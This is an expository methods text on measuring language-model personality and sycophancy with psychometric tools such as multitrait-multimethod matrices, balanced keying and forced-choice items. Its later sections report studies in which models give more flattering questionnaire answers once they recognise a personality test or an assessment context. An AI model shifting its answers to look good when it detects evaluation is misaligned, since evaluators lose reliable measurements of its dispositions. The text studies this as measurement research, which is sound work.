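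A researcher who measured only sycophancy would draw the wrong conclusion from these three figures, because the usual calculation assumes that the methods have only the trait in common. It would put the trait's share at 50% for the questionnaire, 50% for behaviour and 18% for the activation reading, when the true share is 30% for all three. The activation reading would look like the worst method, although it is the least biased. The researcher could not detect the error from the fit, because three trait shares of this kind can always reproduce three correlations exactly.

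Schimmack's *Open Communication about the invalidity of the race IAT*, which reprints a 2010 article, discusses a human case of this kind. In a study of emotion, people's recollections of the past month and their daily ratings agreed with each other more than with ratings by people who knew them. Self-ratings may be more accurate, or the two kinds of self-rating may share a bias. Three methods aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but adding a fourth allows a test. For cheerfulness, Schimmack used ratings of 222 people by themselves, their parents, their college friends and their hometown friends. A model that assumed the methods were independent fitted the data poorly until he added a link between the self-ratings and the college friends' ratings, perhaps because the people rated and their college friends had been at the same parties.

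Schimmack nevertheless argues that one trait is enough for estimating validity, provided that the methods are independent. In his example, a study of 11,284 people, self-reported body weight correlated 0.98 with weight measured on a scale weeks later, and interpreting that correlation doesn't require a second trait. Few measures of a language model's character can be compared with anything as independent as a scale.

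A second trait is more useful when the methods may not be independent. In the sycophancy example, the shared bias would also make questionnaire sycophancy correlate 0.20 with behavioural caution, but its correlation with caution in the activation reading would stay at zero, and this uneven pattern would reveal the bias. If all three methods shared the bias equally, every correlation between different traits and methods would rise to 0.20, and the traits would look related. Campbell and Fiske therefore thought researchers could usually hope only for relative validity. In this case, two measures of the same trait would correlate 0.50, which is still 0.30 above the correlation for different traits.

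The matrix would not reveal some biases. If refusals raised the caution score in all three methods but did not affect the sycophancy score, the only effect would be that the measures of caution agreed more closely, and refusing would be statistically indistinguishable from the trait.

### Estimating the shares

The four criteria rank correlations but do not divide up the variance. An early attempt to do so used a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge with verbal and pictorial questions. Philip Vernon estimated that 61% of the systematic variance came from a general factor, 21.5% from the form of the questions and 11.5% from their content. Campbell and Fiske objected that nobody could tell what the general factor was. It might be practical ability, which the test was meant to measure, or something common to both forms, such as the multiple-choice format or test-taking motivation.

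Later psychologists turned to factor models, which explain the correlations between observed scores through a smaller number of unobserved variables, called factors. The most direct version has correlated traits and correlated methods. *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* writes it as

y = τ + Λ_T T + Λ_M M + e

Here y is the list of a respondent's scores, τ is a list of constants, T and M are the respondent's standings on the trait and method factors, and e is error. The tables Λ_T and Λ_M contain the loadings, which measure how strongly each factor affects each score. When scores and factors are standardised, a squared loading is a share of variance, so the loadings in the worked example are √0.30 and √0.50.

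This factor model allows traits to correlate with other traits and methods with other methods, but assumes that no trait correlates with a method. That assumption may be wrong for language models. A sycophantic language model might also tend to agree with questionnaire items, in which case the trait and the method's bias would rise together.

The model is also hard to estimate. Two traits and three methods give 15 correlations, but the model has 16 unknowns: 12 loadings, one correlation between the traits and three between the methods. Adding a third trait gives 36 correlations for 24 unknowns, but *A Multitrait-Multimethod Model with Minimal Assumptions* points out that the solution is still not unique if all the loadings on each factor are equal.

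In the worked example, traits that correlated 0.2, with trait and method shares of 0.30 and 0.50, gave correlations of 0.30, 0.56 and 0.06. Unrelated traits with shares of 0.24 and 0.56 give the same three correlations if the methods correlate about 0.11, so no amount of data can distinguish the two accounts. Vernon's general factor raises another form of the same problem.

Real loadings are never exactly equal, but when they are close, many different solutions fit the data almost equally well. The software may then fail to settle on a solution, or may return an impossible one, such as one with a negative variance. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that this happens even with simulated data built to match the model. They call the model a conceptual gold standard but not an empirical one.

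Two alternatives are easier to estimate. One, the correlated-uniqueness model, has no method factors. It lets the parts of scores that traits don't explain correlate within the same method, and assumes that scores from different methods are related only through the traits. Conway, Lievens and colleagues used simulations to study the errors that result when this assumption is false (*Bias in the Correlated Uniqueness Model for MTMM Data*).

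The errors can be large. If all three methods in the earlier example with unrelated traits correlate 0.4 with one another, measures of the same trait correlate 0.50 across methods. Measures of different traits correlate 0.50 within a method and 0.20 across methods. The correlated-uniqueness model has to attribute everything the methods have in common to traits. It would therefore estimate a trait share of 0.50 and a method share of 0.30, when the true shares are 0.30 and 0.50. It would also estimate a correlation of 0.40 between two unrelated traits.

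The other alternative uses one fewer method factor than there are methods. The researcher chooses one method as the reference, and the trait factor becomes whatever that method measures reliably. Each remaining method has a factor for the part of its scores that the reference can't predict. *A Multitrait-Multimethod Model with Minimal Assumptions* introduced this approach, and *Analyzing Statistical Mediation with Multiple Informants* prefers it for studies with several informants, partly because its factors have explicit definitions.

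Under this definition, any bias in the reference method becomes part of the "trait". If the questionnaire is the reference in the worked example, 0.50 of its 0.80 reliable variance is questionnaire bias. The "trait" can then predict only 0.30²/0.80, or about 11%, of the variance in rated sycophancy, although 30% of that variance comes from the actual trait. The approach makes most sense when one method is clearly better than the rest, and no such method is yet available for measuring a language model's character.

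Marsh and colleagues report that experts still disagree about which factor model to use. They recommend returning to Campbell and Fiske's comparisons, with correlations corrected for random error and significance tests added. They tried this on 18,047 school students, measuring five traits, such as self-concept and enjoyment-based motivation, in each of five school subjects and treating the subject as the method. Correlations between measures of the same trait in different subjects averaged 0.43. That was 0.28 higher than for different traits in different subjects, but only 0.04 higher than for different traits in the same subject.

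### The Big Five and other human ratings

The best personality data Campbell and Fiske could find came from 124 trainee clinical psychologists. The trainees rated themselves and the three teammates they had lived with for six days, and assessment staff also rated the trainees. Five traits represented the main factors found in all three kinds of rating.

| Trait | Teammates and self | Staff and self | Staff and teammates |
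|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Cheerful | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Serious | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Unshakable poise | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Broad interests | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.47 |

The average correlation between teammates' ratings and self-ratings is 0.30, the same as in the invented matrix. Staff and teammates agreed more, but the staff had seen the teammates' ratings before making their own, so part of that agreement may come from copying. Only assertiveness met the third criterion throughout. Self-ratings also clustered at the favourable end of the scale, which left less variation to correlate with the other ratings.

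Later work examined why the Big Five traits, which are supposed to be largely separate, correlate in questionnaires, with desirable traits tending to go together. Some psychologists concluded that a general factor of personality lies behind all five. *Towards understanding assessments of the big five* compared people's ratings of themselves with ratings by their peers and parents. The three sources agreed about each trait, but different traits correlated only when the ratings came from the same source, as expected from a halo effect.

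In a 2012 meta-analysis, *Separating Method Factors and Higher Order Traits of the Big Five*, Chang, Connelly and Geeza found only weak support for a general factor across informants. Psychologists still debate whether two narrower factors, Stability and Plasticity, each of which groups some of the five traits, are real. Colin DeYoung and colleagues argue that they are, based on self-reports and peer reports, in a newer study described in the University of Minnesota's *Stability and Plasticity*.

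Questionnaires on personality disorders have a similar general factor, and Replication Index's *Personality Disorder Research* (2022) estimates how much of it comes from the rater. One reanalysis used a German sample in which people rated themselves on five broad dimensions of disorder, and someone close to each person rated them too. The comparative fit index measures how well a factor model reproduces the data, with 1 as the maximum and 0.95 a common threshold for good fit. It was 0.295 for a model with five uncorrelated traits and no method factors. Letting the traits correlate raised it to 0.605, and adding a method factor for each kind of rater raised it to 0.957.

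If the general factor were a real disposition to have many disorders, both raters should detect it, and their method factors should correlate strongly. The correlation was 0.27 in the best-fitting version, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.44. A study of older adults and their relatives found a correlation of 0.24. So roughly a quarter of the general factor may be real, and most of it is specific to the rater. Even that quarter is uncertain, because a person who has a good impression of himself may also make a good impression on his relatives.

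### Respondents when the subject is a language model

All these analyses compare respondents who differ from one another. In human studies each respondent is a person, but a researcher studying language models could treat different models, different personas of one model, or repeated samples from one model as the respondents. The resulting correlations would mean something different in each case.

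Different models are the closest equivalent to different people. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Personality Without Persons?*, which asks whether Big Five questionnaires capture differences between models. The main obstacle is sample size. *An other perspective on personality* (2010) combined observers' ratings of 44,178 people, whereas a study of language models might include 20. With 20 respondents, an observed correlation of 0.30 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.16 to 0.66, and one of 0.50 has an interval from 0.07 to 0.77. With intervals this wide, the comparison that the third criterion requires would be close to guesswork. Models from one developer also share training data and methods, so 20 models provide less information than 20 unrelated respondents would.

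Safety training also causes a problem by making models more alike. Campbell and Fiske warned that correlations shrink when respondents vary little in a trait. If training cut the variance in sycophancy to a quarter in the worked example and changed nothing else, the correlation between two measures of sycophancy would fall from 0.30 to about 0.10. The measures would look worse even though they worked just as before. Activation readings are also hard to compare across models, because each model has its own activation space and persona vector. A reading of 5 in one model may be weaker than a reading of 2 in another, so researchers would have to put the readings on a common scale before comparing them.

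Researchers can use personas to get a large enough sample. They can write 500 system prompts, run one model under each, and treat the results as 500 respondents with a wide range of scores. But the differences between these respondents come from the prompts. A prompt that describes a flatterer will probably raise the questionnaire score, the behaviour rating and the activation reading together. Their agreement would be good evidence that all three measures detect the instructed role, but little evidence about whether they can detect a difference in sycophancy between two models without such instructions, which is what a buyer or regulator would want to know.

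Repeated samples from one model are even easier to collect, but they provide the least information about the trait. If the weights and the prompt stay the same, so does the disposition, and the samples differ only by chance. There is therefore no reason to expect questionnaire scores from one set of runs to correlate with behaviour ratings from another, even if both measures are excellent. Repetition is useful for estimating random error, but treating 1,000 samples from one model as 1,000 respondents would make the confidence intervals misleadingly narrow without adding any information about differences between models.

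### What counts as a separate method

The choice of methods needs the same care. Schimmack criticises a study that treated four answer formats for self-reported mood as four methods, because someone who wants to look good can do so in any format. Giving a language model the same questionnaire with five-point and seven-point scales would have the same weakness. *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models* (Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart, 2015) distinguishes interchangeable methods, such as raters picked at random from a group, from methods that differ in kind, and argues that each design needs its own factor model. Five judge models scoring the same replies are close to interchangeable, while a questionnaire and an activation reading differ in kind.

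Activation readings are not fully independent of behaviour ratings when the same judge filters the responses for a persona vector and rates the model's behaviour. The judge's bias against tentative wording could then affect both measures. Using a different judge for the behaviour ratings would help, though both judges may well have the same bias.

In one matrix, a system prompt can define either the respondents or the methods, but not both. Its effect counts as trait variance if each persona is a respondent, and as method variance if the prompts are different ways of measuring one trait in the same model. Campbell and Fiske made the same point about response styles: a psychologist studying anxiety treats a tendency to agree as a nuisance, but one studying acquiescence wants to measure it.

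That flexibility is useful for persona vectors. A researcher who suspects that a callousness vector contains refusal can add refusal to the matrix as a separate trait, with its own questionnaire, behaviour ratings and activation reading. If callousness and refusal correlated highly in the activation readings alone, that would suggest the vectors are contaminated. If they also correlated highly across methods, the two dispositions might really be related, or all the methods might share a bias. Two measures of callousness might also fail to agree with each other. Campbell and Fiske's possible explanations are that neither method measures the trait, that only one does, or that the trait is not a single disposition.

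## How much of a model's questionnaire profile is yes-saying or no-saying?

Acquiescence is easier to separate from a trait than refusal is, because researchers can do it with a single questionnaire. A model that agrees with both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items contradicts itself, so with enough items of both kinds, researchers can estimate the trait and the tendency to agree separately.

### The balanced-keying correction

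The correction follows from the questionnaire formula given earlier, in which an answer equals m + k(θ − m) + b + ε. Averaging over many items removes most of the random error ε. Let F be the mean answer to the forward-keyed items, and R the mean answer to the reverse-keyed items before the scorer flips them. Setting k to +1 and −1 gives

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

The trait θ disappears when one adds the two means, and the lean b disappears when one subtracts them. Meyer and colleagues therefore estimate the two quantities as

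trait = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on forward-keyed neuroticism items and 3.4 on reverse-keyed ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its estimated trait score is 3 + (4.2 − 3.4)/2 = 3.4, and its yes-saying bias is (4.2 + 3.4)/2 − 3 = 0.8. A questionnaire with only forward-keyed items would give a neuroticism score of 4.2, and one with only reverse-keyed items would give 6 − 3.4 = 2.6. A researcher could therefore make the same model look anxious or calm by choosing which items to include.

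Many questionnaires contain both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items but in unequal numbers, so the usual scoring removes only part of the bias. On a questionnaire with eight forward-keyed and two reverse-keyed items, the model above would score 3.88. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) notes that the widely used Political Compass Test also has uneven keying, so a habit of agreeing can shift a model's apparent politics.

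Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. They subtracted the flipped reverse-keyed mean from the forward-keyed mean on 50 Big Five items, which gives twice the bias b. The difference was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while about a million people who had taken the test online averaged close to zero. All three models leaned towards agreeing, but three are too few to show whether models generally do.

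### The 56-model study

Meyer and colleagues extended the comparison to 56 models and asked how much of the difference between models comes from bias. Their calculation treats each model as one respondent and assumes that trait and bias are unrelated across respondents. If the trait has variance V_θ and the bias has variance V_b, then F and R each have variance V_θ + V_b, and their covariance is V_b − V_θ. The correlation between them is

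ρ = (V_b − V_θ)/(V_b + V_θ)

Rearranging gives the bias share, the fraction of the differences between respondents that comes from bias:

V_b/(V_θ + V_b) = (1 + ρ)/2

If respondents differ only in the trait, those with high forward means have low reverse means, so ρ is −1 and the bias share is 0. If they differ only in bias, ρ is +1 and the share is 1. Random error moves ρ towards zero and the share towards one half.

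Of the 56 models, 46 were open-weight, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary. Each answered the 300 items of the IPIP-NEO, one item per conversation. The human data came from 20,993 people. The table gives the correlation between forward and reverse means for each trait.

| Trait | People | All 56 models | 51 models that varied their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
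| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

The bias share was 81–90% in models and 9–16% in people. Five models answered every item with the same number, which is pure bias. Without them, the correlations in the last column imply shares of about 78–87%, so those five models do not explain the result. The exact figures are less certain than the contrast with people. For agreeableness, the 95% confidence interval for the models' correlation corresponds to a bias share between 71% and 88%, and it would be wider if it allowed for the similarity of models from the same family.

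### Why a biased questionnaire looks reliable

Researchers often defend a questionnaire by showing that answers to its items are correlated. They usually report Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of items and their average correlation. Meyer and colleagues checked this kind of consistency on 29 instruments. Five were the Big Five scales, and the other 24 measured attitudes to risk through questionnaires and behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries. In a lottery task, balanced keying means the riskier option is sometimes A and sometimes B.

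Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average inter-item correlation in models' answers, compared with −0.41 in people's. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' average inter-item correlation was 0.61, and their alphas ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, which most psychologists would consider good. On balanced instruments, the average inter-item correlation was close to zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52.

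An invented ten-item questionnaire shows how bias can inflate alpha when all items are keyed the same way. Suppose the trait accounts for 10% of the variance in each answer, bias for 50% and random error for 40%. Two items with the same keying correlate 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.60. Two items with opposite keying correlate 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40 after the reverse-keyed answers are flipped, because flipping makes the bias lower the correlation instead of raising it. Ten forward-keyed items have an alpha of 0.94, while five forward-keyed and five reverse-keyed items have an average correlation of 0.04 and an alpha of 0.32.

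The balanced version is still the better measure. The bias lowers the correlations between its items but cancels out in the total score, so the trait accounts for 71% of the variance in that score, compared with 16% for the forward-keyed version. Models may therefore have the trait even if alpha is low on a short balanced questionnaire, but the low alpha does show that the high alphas in earlier studies are poor evidence for it.

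### Negation, prompting and model size

Reverse-keyed items often contain a "not", and language models sometimes mishandle negation, which could also produce contradictory answers. However, when Meyer and colleagues removed the reverse-keyed items with negations, the correlations between forward and reverse means changed by only −0.03 to +0.08. The link between keying and consistency also persisted, with a correlation between −0.83 and −0.95, across ten ways of presenting the questions. These varied the order of the options, whether earlier items were visible, and how the answer was read.

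Larger open-weight models had slightly less bias, but the trend was not statistically significant for any trait. On the personality and risk instruments that allow a comparison, the average size of the bias was 0.23 in proprietary models and 0.48 in open-weight ones. The profile of the average person had a bias of 0.09, but averaging thousands of people cancels out real biases in opposite directions as well as noise. Compared with individual people on the Big Five, the proprietary models' median bias was about the same for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large for openness and extraversion. The ten proprietary models are too few to calculate a reliable bias share for them alone.

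Bias was also larger on the risk instruments (0.51) than on the personality questionnaire (0.30). Meyer and colleagues suggest that training data may contain more material about personality tests than about risk instruments. If so, some of the apparent consistency on the IPIP-NEO could come from the models' familiarity with the test.

### Large bias or small differences in the trait?

The bias share can be high because bias varies a lot or because the trait varies little. Suppose that, among people, the trait has a standard deviation of 0.6 and the bias 0.2. The bias share is then 0.04/0.40, or 10%. If models had the same spread of bias but a trait standard deviation of 0.1, their share would be 0.04/0.05, or 80%. Both factors seem to contribute in practice, since the models in the study varied more than people in bias and less in the estimated trait.

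The small spread in the trait is hard to interpret. A model that answers 4 to every item gets an estimated trait of exactly 3, the midpoint, even though its answers contain no information about the trait. A corrected score near 3 can therefore mean that a model is moderately neurotic or that the questionnaire did not measure its neuroticism.

A larger study also suggests that models differ little on the Big Five. Zierahn and colleagues first compared five inventories and found that the original items, written for people, did not suit language models well enough, but that adapted versions could. They then gave the best inventory to 244 models from 49 families, and differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores. This is compatible with a bias share of 81–90%, because that share is a percentage of the differences between models, not of the total variance. If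 bias also made up most of that 3%, the trait would account for very little of the total variance.

Models may still differ in ways that Big Five questionnaires miss. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how emotionally arousing or how concrete a word is. They modelled each rating as

rating = overall mean + word + model + (model × word) + noise

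The "word" term is the consensus among models, and the "model" term is a model's general tendency to give high or low ratings. The interaction is a model's distinctive rating of a particular word, such as rating "thunder" as unusually exciting. It accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, and between 4.8% and 34.0% on individual scales. A model's distinctive ratings on one scale were easier to predict from its own ratings on other scales than from other models' ratings.

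So models differ in stable ways that a general lean can't explain. But distinctive word ratings are not character traits, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the ratings predict behaviour. Their formula also counts any general lean as bias. A model that rates every word as less moral than other models do might be rating morality more harshly or just tending to pick low numbers, and we can't tell which without a reverse-keyed version of the scale.

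### Does post-training cause the bias?

Meyer and colleagues found that some models leaned towards high numbers and others towards low ones. They therefore doubt that the bias comes from training models to please users, which might be expected to make them agree with statements. Each model's lean was fairly stable within a type of instrument, so it was not random error either.

Human acquiescence also runs in both directions, which weakens the argument. In a Brazilian study of school students, *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills*, the average answer across balanced items was 2.95, just below the midpoint of 3, but the standard deviation between students was 0.37 because some agreed too readily and others too rarely. Post-training could likewise push models in different directions, since developers use different data and reward different styles.

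A better test would compare models before and after post-training, but Meyer and colleagues included only post-trained models. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) made this comparison with the Llama 2 family. They reworded 176 survey questions to invite agreement ("Wouldn't you agree that ..."). The models changed their answers more before training on human feedback than after it, which suggests that the training made them less sensitive to the wording. Across all nine models in the study, there was no consistent tendency to agree.

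Post-training could also affect the trait estimate. Suppose a model's true neuroticism is 3, but it gives the flattering answers of 2 to "I worry about things" and 4 to "I keep my cool". Then F is 2 and R is 4, so the estimated trait is 2 instead of 3, and the estimated bias is 0. Balanced keying can't separate socially desirable responding from the trait, because the flattering answer is to agree with one kind of item and disagree with the other. Removing it requires another method, such as forcing a choice between equally flattering statements.

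Zierahn and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored higher than their base versions on socially desirable traits, and that four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92. A shared tendency to give the approved answer would produce that pattern. This tendency can also overlap with yes-saying. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) reports that reverse-coding every item reduced GPT-4's shift towards desirable answers from 0.81 to 0.38 points.

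### Do models lean towards yes or no?

Studies that directly test yes/no questions differ on whether models lean towards yes or no. Braun collected answers to 37,975 question variations from five models, using legal texts in English, German and Polish. One neutral question asks whether a contract clause is valid or void. Other versions ask whether it is valid, whether the model agrees that it is valid, and whether the model disagrees. In English, every model rejected the stated option more often with the plain yes/no wording than with the neutral wording. GPT-4o rejected it 1,265 times out of 3,394 with the neutral wording and 2,145 times with the yes/no wording. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

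Braun's conclusion that the models favour the word "no" even when it means agreement depends on the baseline used. In the "disagree" version, "no" means accepting the stated option, but Braun compared the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model had rejected that option under the neutral wording. GPT-4o had accepted the option 2,129 times under the neutral wording, so if it were consistent, it would have answered "no" 2,129 times. It did so 1,476 times, and the other four models also gave fewer "no" answers than consistency would require. The counts fit a tendency to reject the stated option better than a preference for the word "no".

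Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, use a measure that needs no neutral version. They ask two opposite questions and calculate

yes/no bias = P(yes to one) + P(yes to its opposite) − 1

A consistent respondent says yes to exactly one of two opposite questions and scores 0. On this measure, Braun's English counts for "agree" and "disagree" give −0.02 for GPT-4o and between +0.20 and +0.30 for the other four models, so those four lean towards yes. The counts come from legal questions with one prompt per version, which is a narrow basis for either conclusion.

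Later evidence suggests that the direction depends on the model. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models questions with known answers, such as whether someone who "must" be at a party is probably there. Each model's score was its accuracy on questions where the answer was yes minus its accuracy on questions where the answer was no. Fifteen models leaned towards yes and 14 towards no, with scores ranging from +0.84 to −0.66. Within the Qwen 3 family, the smallest model scored +0.84 and the 14-billion-parameter model scored −0.39.

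Because the questions have correct answers, these leanings can't be opinions. They also appeared in questions without negation. But only nine of the 29 models were right more than half the time on both kinds of question, and Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever possible. A model that cannot work out the answer may default to one answer, so the bias could be smaller on easier questions or with reasoning. The same leanings could affect steering vectors built from yes/no answers.

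In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) measured how much of this bias comes from the words "yes" and "no" and how much from the order of the answers. Huang asked ten frontier models about moral dilemmas, varying whether the question was about approving or opposing an action, which answer came first, and whether the answers were labelled "yes" and "no" or with neutral labels such as A and B. On a scale from −1 to +1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from the order of the answers.

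GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no bias on the ordinary yes/no comparison (−0.08), but with the neutral labels it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42, even after Huang had balanced the order and the labels. A test that only reverses the question would have missed this bias. Balanced wording is therefore necessary, but it does not reveal every kind of acquiescence.

Huang also found that bias was largest when a model was undecided. In the fitted formula, the probability of endorsing a course of action is

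p = σ((θ ± m)/s)

where θ is the model's stance, m is now the push from the wording, s is how gradually the model's answers change with its stance, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. With m = 0.3 and s = 0.2, an undecided model (θ = 0) endorses the action 82% of the time under one wording and 18% under the other. A model with a strong stance (θ = 0.9) does so more than 99% and 95% of the time.

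This may help explain the 56-model study's results. A language model has little basis for answering "I like to go to parties", so the format may determine its answer. The same model could show much less bias on items about things it does, such as correcting a user's mistake.

### Other ways to remove the lean

Centring is the simplest alternative to the half-difference formula. The researcher subtracts each respondent's average answer from all of that respondent's answers, then flips the reverse-keyed items. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* uses this method with a balanced 60-item inventory. For the model with means of 4.2 and 3.4, the overall average is 3.8. Subtracting it leaves +0.4 and −0.4, and flipping the second gives a trait score 0.4 above the midpoint, as before.

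The two methods give different results when the keying is uneven. With eight forward-keyed items and two reverse-keyed ones, the overall average is 4.04, and centring puts the trait at 3.26 instead of 3.4. With only forward-keyed items, centring sets everyone's score to the midpoint, which removes the trait. Researchers can reduce this problem by calculating the average from a balanced set of items covering many traits, if a respondent's lean is similar across those items.

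A random-intercept factor model estimates the lean and the traits together. Aichholzer (2014), in *Random intercept EFA of personality scales*, writes it as

y = τ + Λη + 1·α + ε

This model resembles the earlier factor model with traits and methods, except that η now stands for the respondent's traits and a single lean α replaces the method factors. The data determine the traits' loadings, but the lean's loading is fixed at 1 for every item, whatever the item's keying. The model assumes the lean is unrelated to the traits. If all the items were forward-keyed, a trait could have the same loadings as α, and the two would be indistinguishable in the data.

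In a German sample, Aichholzer found that α accounted for 2.8% of the variance in answers to one Big Five questionnaire and 7.5% in another. Including it brought the items closer to the expected five factors. The method is most useful for analysing individual items. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* explains that the total score of a fully balanced scale already cancels acquiescence, but a model of its items still needs a factor for it. *Awareness Is Bliss* (D'Urso, Tijmstra and colleagues, 2022) found that without this factor, strong acquiescence often appears as an additional one. A researcher might mistake that additional factor for a trait. For language models, the main obstacle is sample size, since 56 models are far too few for a detailed factor model of 300 items.

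As an easier alternative, Meyer and colleagues propose reversing the answer scale on half of the items, so that 1 sometimes means "strongly agree". Nobody has yet tested this, but it should cancel a preference for high numbers without any new items. It would not cancel a preference for the word "agree", which would still raise the score on every forward-keyed item.

These corrections all assume that the bias shifts every answer by the same amount. *Measuring single constructs by single items* says that forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items are unlikely to draw equal acquiescence, even in people. The ends of the scale also cause errors. A model with a true trait of 4.5 and a bias of +1 should average 5.5 on forward-keyed items, but the scale stops at 5. Its reverse-keyed mean is 2.5, so the half-difference formula gives a trait of 4.25 and a bias of 0.75, both too low.

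## Can questionnaires stop models from choosing the flattering answer?

Balanced keying removes acquiescence from a score, but it doesn't remove socially desirable responding, which depends on each statement's content. Researchers can measure how much answers change when a good impression matters, design a questionnaire in which the answers are equally flattering, or flag respondents whose answers are implausibly flattering.

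### Measuring the shift

The oldest tool is the scale of statements that are too good to be true, which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces to the 1950s. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) gave GPT a later inventory of this kind, and GPT scored high by human standards on managing others' impressions. The same study tried an overclaiming test, which includes invented words such as "choraline" to catch people who claim to know them, but dropped it because GPT scored perfectly twice.

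A language model's high score on a social desirability scale is hard to interpret because some of the flattering answers, such as "I have never dropped litter", are true of a model.

Comparing two conditions avoids this problem. The researcher gives the same questionnaire twice, first with an instruction to answer honestly and then with an instruction to make the best possible impression. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, express the difference as a standardised shift. For each respondent i and each trait,

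Δᵢ = score under "best impression" − score under "honest"

d = mean of Δ / standard deviation of Δ

They reverse the sign for neuroticism, so a positive d always means a move towards the desirable end.

The denominator of d needs care because language models respond very uniformly. If the average rise is 0.6 points, d is 1.5 when the rises have a standard deviation of 0.4, but 3 when the standard deviation is 0.2. The choice of standard deviation also matters. In O'Malley (2026), *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, GPT-4o mini's anxiety score moved by 8.6 standard deviations when measured against the variation in its own repeated answers, but by only 2.4 when measured against the variation between people.

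The contrast also misses any flattery already present in the "honest" answers. Suppose a model's true conscientiousness is 3, its honest score is 4.2 and its best-impression score is 4.8. The shift is 0.6, but the honest score is already 1.2 too high. A model that always gave the most flattering answer would have a shift of zero.

### First findings in language models

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* gave the first clear evidence that models choose flattering answers even when not told to impress anyone. The study varied how many items of a 100-item Big Five questionnaire a model saw at once. When the number rose from one to 20, GPT-4's conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average change across the five traits was 1.2 human standard deviations. Scores moved in the socially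 desirable direction for every model tested, and tended to move further for larger and newer models.

The researchers attributed this to the models recognising a personality test. After seeing five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the test more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey had about the same effect as showing it five items, even when it saw only one.

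O'Malley found similar shifts in April 2025 with four OpenAI models, which answered questionnaires on anxiety, depression, drinking and lifestyle as "a random member of the public". In 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers were significantly healthier when the model received all the items together. GPT-4o mini's depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27. But its answers to the drinking questionnaire indicated more alcohol use when it received all the items together.

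The shift in scores could have causes other than flattery. O'Malley points out that a longer prompt may change the tone of the answers, and that a model may choose a middle option when it sees an item in isolation. GPT-4o and o1 scored 13.5 on the depression questionnaire when they saw the items one at a time, which is the midpoint for nine items scored from 0 to 3. GPT-4's one-item scores in the earlier study were also mostly close to 3, the midpoint of that scale. Part of the shift may therefore be a change from uninformative answers to informative ones. The effect of naming the survey is harder to explain this way, because GPT-4 still saw only one item.

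In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same multiple-choice scenarios under different introductions. There were about 1,000 scenarios for each of three undesirable traits: Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation), narcissism and psychopathy. One introduction said that nobody would judge the answers. Another described an assessment for a job at a psychological treatment centre, without saying how to respond. Most models gave fewer manipulative and narcissistic answers in the job assessment, and all seven gave fewer psychopathic ones, though some had given almost none to begin with.

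An introduction about a leadership job that involved harming employees had the opposite effect on most models, but less consistently. When Popa and colleagues told the models to project "a ruthless strategic profile", most raised their Machiavellianism and narcissism scores by more than 70 percentage points. The models had therefore scored low under neutral instructions even though they were able to choose the other answers. But an explicit order to appear ruthless tests compliance with a role as much as impression management.

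Refusal also affected this experiment. Between 37% and 61% of GPT-4.1's answers were missing or filtered, mostly when Popa and colleagues told it to fake severe impairment for a court. Its remaining answers showed some of the largest increases in the undesirable traits. If the missing answers came from the worst scenarios, the reported shift covers only the milder ones.

### Pairs of equally flattering statements

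A forced-choice questionnaire asks which of two statements fits the respondent better. To build one, a researcher has raters judge how desirable each statement is, then pairs statements that measure different traits but have nearly the same rating. Okada and colleagues paired "Respect others" (agreeableness) with "Remain calm under pressure" (low neuroticism), both rated 9.00 out of 9. They also paired "Get back at others" with "Shirk my duties", both rated 1.03. Because both statements in a pair look equally good or bad, a respondent trying to look good has to choose based on which is more accurate.

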